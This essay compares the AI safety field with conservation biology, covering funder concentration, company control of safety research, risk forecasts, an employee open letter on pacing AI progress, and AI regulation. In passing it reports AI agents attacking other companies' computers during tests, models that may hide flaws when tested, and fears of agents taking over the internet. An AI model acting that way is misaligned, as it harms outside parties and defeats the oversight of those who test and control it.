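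Gawlik argued that people were doing conservation biology long before it had a society, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, make a similar case for AI safety. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, found by November 2023. The largest group was about coping with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest was about undesirable behaviour by the system. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that very few of the papers dealt with extinction, while about two thirds proposed or tested a remedy.

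The review's method partly explains these results. The search terms included "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, and the review left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people discuss extinction most. The review is good evidence that many engineers were working on safer AI without belonging to the movement, but it can't show what the movement's own members work on.

AI safety may also be repeating conservation biology's slow turn towards the social sciences. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. The technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less than the others did, and to collaborate less with other disciplines. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference that brings safety and ethics together, so the divide is probably wider among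 researchers who don't attend it.

### One large funder

Conservation organizations get money from members, governments, companies and many foundations. AI safety's nonprofits depend heavily on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation gives its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field:

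| Year | Committed |
|---|---:|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Longview Philanthropy, another prominent donor, directed just over $60 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

Outsiders can't easily check such totals. Transformer found only about $205 million in AI grants from Coefficient since January 2024, far less than the $519 million the foundation reports for 2024 and 2025. Transformer's count probably stopped before the end of 2025, and the *Bulletin* mentions grants that aren't public. Halpern and colleagues had similar trouble finding out where conservation organizations spent their money.

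The Nature Conservancy was spending on a similar scale two decades earlier, but about half of its money went on land. AI safety has no equivalent of land to buy. Its grants pay for researchers, training programs and conferences, so a single funder has a great deal of influence over who enters the field and what they study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers) "misguided", and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Even if he is wrong about the research, AI safety researchers who disagree with a funder have fewer alternatives than conservation biologists did. A biologist who disliked the hotspot map could apply to an organization with a different map. Coefficient's defenders can fairly reply that federal agencies showed little interest in alignment,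 so much of this work might not exist without Coefficient.

New donors may bring a different problem, because the money for checking on AI companies would rise and fall with the value of those companies. A similar arrangement in conservation biology would be to fund fellowships for owl biologists from an endowment of timber shares. Semafor calls Coefficient a favourite of executives at Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei helped to found, and expects it to handle much of the giving by people whom AI has made rich. TNW cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, though only some of that will go to AI safety.

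### If timber companies had employed the owl biologists

ExxonMobil and Shell gave money to conservation organizations, but AI companies employ many of the safety researchers and also build the systems those researchers worry about. A closer parallel would be a timber company that hired the owl biologists, decided which forests they could enter, and read their papers before anyone else.

Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish around 2022. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. These are recollections from people who have left one company. If they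 are accurate, the bias is the opposite of the one Kareiva described, in which reviewers attacked good news. Readers of a company's safety research may have to allow for both the researchers' expectation of disaster and the company's interest in selling its product.

The timber parallel fails in several ways. A timber company earns nothing extra when owls survive, but customers will pay more for an AI system that reliably does what they ask, so an AI company has its own reasons to fund some safety work. Its commercial interests conflict most with safety when a finding would delay a product. Some AI companies also have founders who were already worried about the risks. Amodei led the safety team at OpenAI before leaving to start Anthropic, whereas no timber company was founded out of concern for owls. Campos and Schiff describe a field split over whether such companies reduce the danger or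 do the most to accelerate it.

Money and research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful, whereas counting owls doesn't contribute to logging. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million. The grant's effect is disputed, and no one can observe what would have happened without it. Critics say it sped up the development of the dangerous systems it was supposed to make safer. Others answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety.

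The Forest Service may be a better parallel to an AI company than any timber company is, because it sold the trees and also employed Eric Forsman, who testified in court about its plans for the owl. Other biologists could walk into the same public forests and check what he said. Outside researchers can't do that with a model that exists only on a company's computers, and a safety researcher who resigns in protest usually loses access to it too.

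## AI safety's forecasts, advocacy and legal footing set beside conservation biology's

Biologists can calculate extinction rates from recorded extinctions, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate a rate for AI catastrophes in the same way. Suppose that companies have released 100 advanced models without a catastrophe. If each release had carried an independent 3% risk, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no catastrophe. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore rules out only risks above about 3% per release, and a 3% risk would be far too high to be reassuring. The record is even weaker evidence about the next model, which will probably be more capable than the first 100.

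Navaie contrasts this with commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Aircraft engineers know the main ways a plane can fail and have decades of accident data. Alignment researchers have neither, and they also have to consider that a model may behave well during a test only to hide its flaws, a problem biologists don't face when they count owls. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents attacked outside companies' computers during tests, at least gave the field some observed failures to study.

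### Dates, definitions and probabilities

Most AI forecasts are about when the technology will reach some level of ability, not whether it will cause a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The questions covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The overall chance of AGI by 2039 is therefore roughly 20% (80% × 25%).

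The AI Futures Project is known for short AGI timelines. It published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, three of the project's researchers moved their forecasts later during 2025, and two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs back earlier in 2026. The project shortened its timelines slightly further in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*.

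Part of the gap between the two groups comes from their definitions. The AI Futures Project's model predicts an "Automated Coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system could exist many years before one that also outperforms most lawyers and accountants. Readers who treat both as forecasts of "human-level AI" make the same kind of mistake as those who thought the species Wilson described as doomed were already extinct.

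Some AI forecasts have already been wrong. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which was as mistaken as Ehrlich's forecast of extinctions by 2000. Some more recent forecasts have underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The public's median forecast was 3 hours, and the experts' was 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organization METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December, and AI might soon pass the experts' forecast too.

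Tests like this can show which forecasters understand the pace of progress, but not who is right about catastrophe. Someone could predict every benchmark result correctly and still be wrong about whether a very capable system would resist correction.

Estimates of that danger differ widely. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Alexander also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, put the chance of destruction at between 10% and 50%, and that Kokotajlo puts it at about 80%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. These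 are personal judgements, and surveying more researchers would measure them more precisely without supplying the missing accident data.

The spread matters less for precautions that would cause small losses than for those that would cause large ones. Suppose that slowing AI down would certainly prevent a catastrophe and would cause 1% as much loss as the catastrophe. Under the rule from the logging example, someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 80% should both support the slowdown. If it would cause 30% as much loss, only the second person should. If it would cause 1% as much loss but had only a one in ten chance of working, the risk would have to be above 10% to justify it, so the first person would have no clear reason to support it.

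### A letter signed inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of progress.

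The signatories asked for the means to slow down, without saying that anyone should use them yet. This is a low-burden precaution in the sense above, which helps explain why people with very different estimates of the risk could sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, reprints a tally by Andrew Trask from the evening of the launch. By then 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn and include people who don't do research, and many employees may not have had time to decide, so the tally doesn't show whether most employees agreed.

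Unlike many signatories of a conservation society's letter, some who signed "Pacing the Frontier" have worked directly on what worries them and know of results their employers haven't published. That makes their opinion more informative, but it also means outsiders can't check the evidence behind it.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft. He objected to the phrase "emerging risks" because he suspected the public would take it to mean agents breaking out of tests, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. Zvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it because it let more people sign. Lackey complained about preferences that look like findings, while Soares complained about a frightening forecast that looks routine. In both cases, a legislator could support a request without understanding what the experts meant by it.

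These employees also risked less by signing than Eric Forsman may have risked by testifying against his own agency. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Dario Amodei signed it. People who resign give stronger evidence of sincerity. Alexander mentions Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticize it, though this could have cost him $2 million. But sincere people can still be wrong, as Ehrlich was.

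### The executive who wants to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, though they need not stop. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company that summer. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

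Amodei also worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Unlike most forecasts of extinction debt, this one has a date, but "could be capable" is hard to test. If September 2027 passes without a takeover, he could say that the agents had the ability and that better safeguards stopped them, and he might be right. He could make the forecast easier to check by naming a test that he expects models to pass by then.

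Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that the investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving. He argued that a slowdown helps the leading companies and that talk of danger is useful hype before they sell shares to the public. Similarly, a timber executive who says logging is moving too fast and asks the government to limit every company's harvest may really care about owls, but the limit would also raise the price of timber. If the government based each company's share on its current harvest, the limit would also keep newcomers out.

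Karpf (2026) makes the most careful version of this criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believing that Amodei's concern is genuine but that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf pays particular attention to the outside evaluators, whom Amodei compares to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that supervisors work in banks because governments require it. Karpf also argues that if Anthropic's investors pay the evaluators well, they aren't independent, and if they earn a fifth of what the staff at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

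Alexander replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, and that Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that he didn't invent the danger to sell a product. But it doesn't answer Karpf, because a person can sincerely believe something for thirteen years and still favour the remedy that costs his own company least. Self-interest would show in the details of the rules, such as whether a small company could afford to comply with them.

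David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But competitors who jointly limit what they produce may break antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason. Each company can still slow down on its own. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that none of the companies supporting the proposal had by then named a model that it would delay as a result. However, OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind after its own security incidents, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*.

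Others think the warnings are wrong. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", and LeCun called Amodei deluded. Julian Simon and Lomborg challenged biologists in a better way, by asking for evidence of the extinctions that their forecasts implied. An AI sceptic can ask for evidence of catastrophes, but most people who fear one would reply that they don't expect it until systems are more capable. That reply is reasonable, but it means that almost no evidence available now could count against the forecast. Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company too, so arguments about motives apply to both sides and settle little.

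### Which findings on trust might carry over

None of the experiments on advocacy and credibility tested AI researchers or the head of a company preparing to sell shares. Beall and colleagues' finding that readers distrust self-promotion but not persuasion seems the most likely to apply, because it concerns the speaker more than the topic. If it does, an executive who warns about his own product risks more credibility by looking self-interested than by recommending a policy, and a professor or former employee could make the same recommendation with less risk to their credibility.

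The finding that only some proposals reduce credibility probably applies to AI safety too. Most people lose nothing when the government studies ways to slow AI down, just as few of Beall and colleagues' readers owned coastal land. A proposal to limit the AI tools people use at work might reduce credibility, as the compulsory flu shot did.

AI safety researchers may not start with the trust that scientists have. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest, but adds that people in AI safety may not think of themselves as scientists. Trump's attack on Amodei's warning could also divide opinion along political lines, as the March for Science did.

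### Who can take an AI company to court

The spotted owl's defenders had laws that bound government agencies and let citizens sue, whereas the European Union's AI Act puts the main duties on the developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks. If training the model took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model directly or through outside experts, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

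American states are writing rules of their own, including Illinois with SB 315 and New York with the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The differences from the owl's case are easiest to see side by side:

| | Who must produce evidence | Who may check it | Who may go to court |
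|---|---|---|---|
| Owl laws | Government agencies | Judges, using evidence from any biologist | Citizens, campaign groups and companies |
| EU AI Act | The developer | The European Commission and experts it appoints | The developer, to contest the Commission's decisions |
| RAISE Act | The developer | State officials | The state's attorney general |

Neither AI law lets the public sue the developer for breaking it. Under the European law, a company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission, but the Commission decides what to do. If officials ignore the evidence, as the Fish and Wildlife Service did when it first refused to list the owl, outsiders will find it much harder to make a judge intervene. Citizen suits would have a drawback in AI too, because a company could use them to delay a rival's model.

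Judges also face different questions in the two fields. William Dwyer could ask whether the Forest Service had a plan that would keep the owl population viable. Under the RAISE Act, a judge will mostly decide whether a developer published its plan and made the required reports. That resembles asking whether a timber company filed its own owl plan, which it could do properly even if the owls died out. The European law is closer to the law in the owl case because it requires developers to reduce the risk itself, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

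Someone who fears a future catastrophe would have trouble suing in an American federal court, even under a suitable law, because plaintiffs must show an injury that is actual or imminent. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by conservationists who hoped to see endangered animals abroad again but had no definite plans to go. A person who thinks a model released in 2028 might kill everyone would find it even harder to show an imminent injury. Observed failures help more with legislators. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from lawmakers behind three state laws, cites recent incidents and calls them a "warning shot".

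### Evidence that goes out of date

The owl was the same species before and after Dwyer's injunction, and Lande's estimate of its decline held up for decades. An AI company, however, may replace a model before a court can hear a case about it, and tests of the old model may reveal little about the new one. Amodei makes a similar point when he compares studying the models of 2023 to learning human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, some of today's safety research will also go out of date quickly. A law requiring regulators to use the best available evidence would help less with AI than it did with owls, unless it also required developers to test each new model.

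Regulators also have to see what they are regulating. Anyone can photograph a clearcut from a plane, but a data centre training a more powerful AI model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries couldn't detect from a distance, and that later arms treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. Officials could check how many chips a company buys or how much electricity it uses, but a company that finds a more efficient way to train its models can speed up without using more of either. To enforce a limit on the speed of AI progress, a government would need inspectors inside the company, and would have to pay them enough to keep the company from hiring them away.
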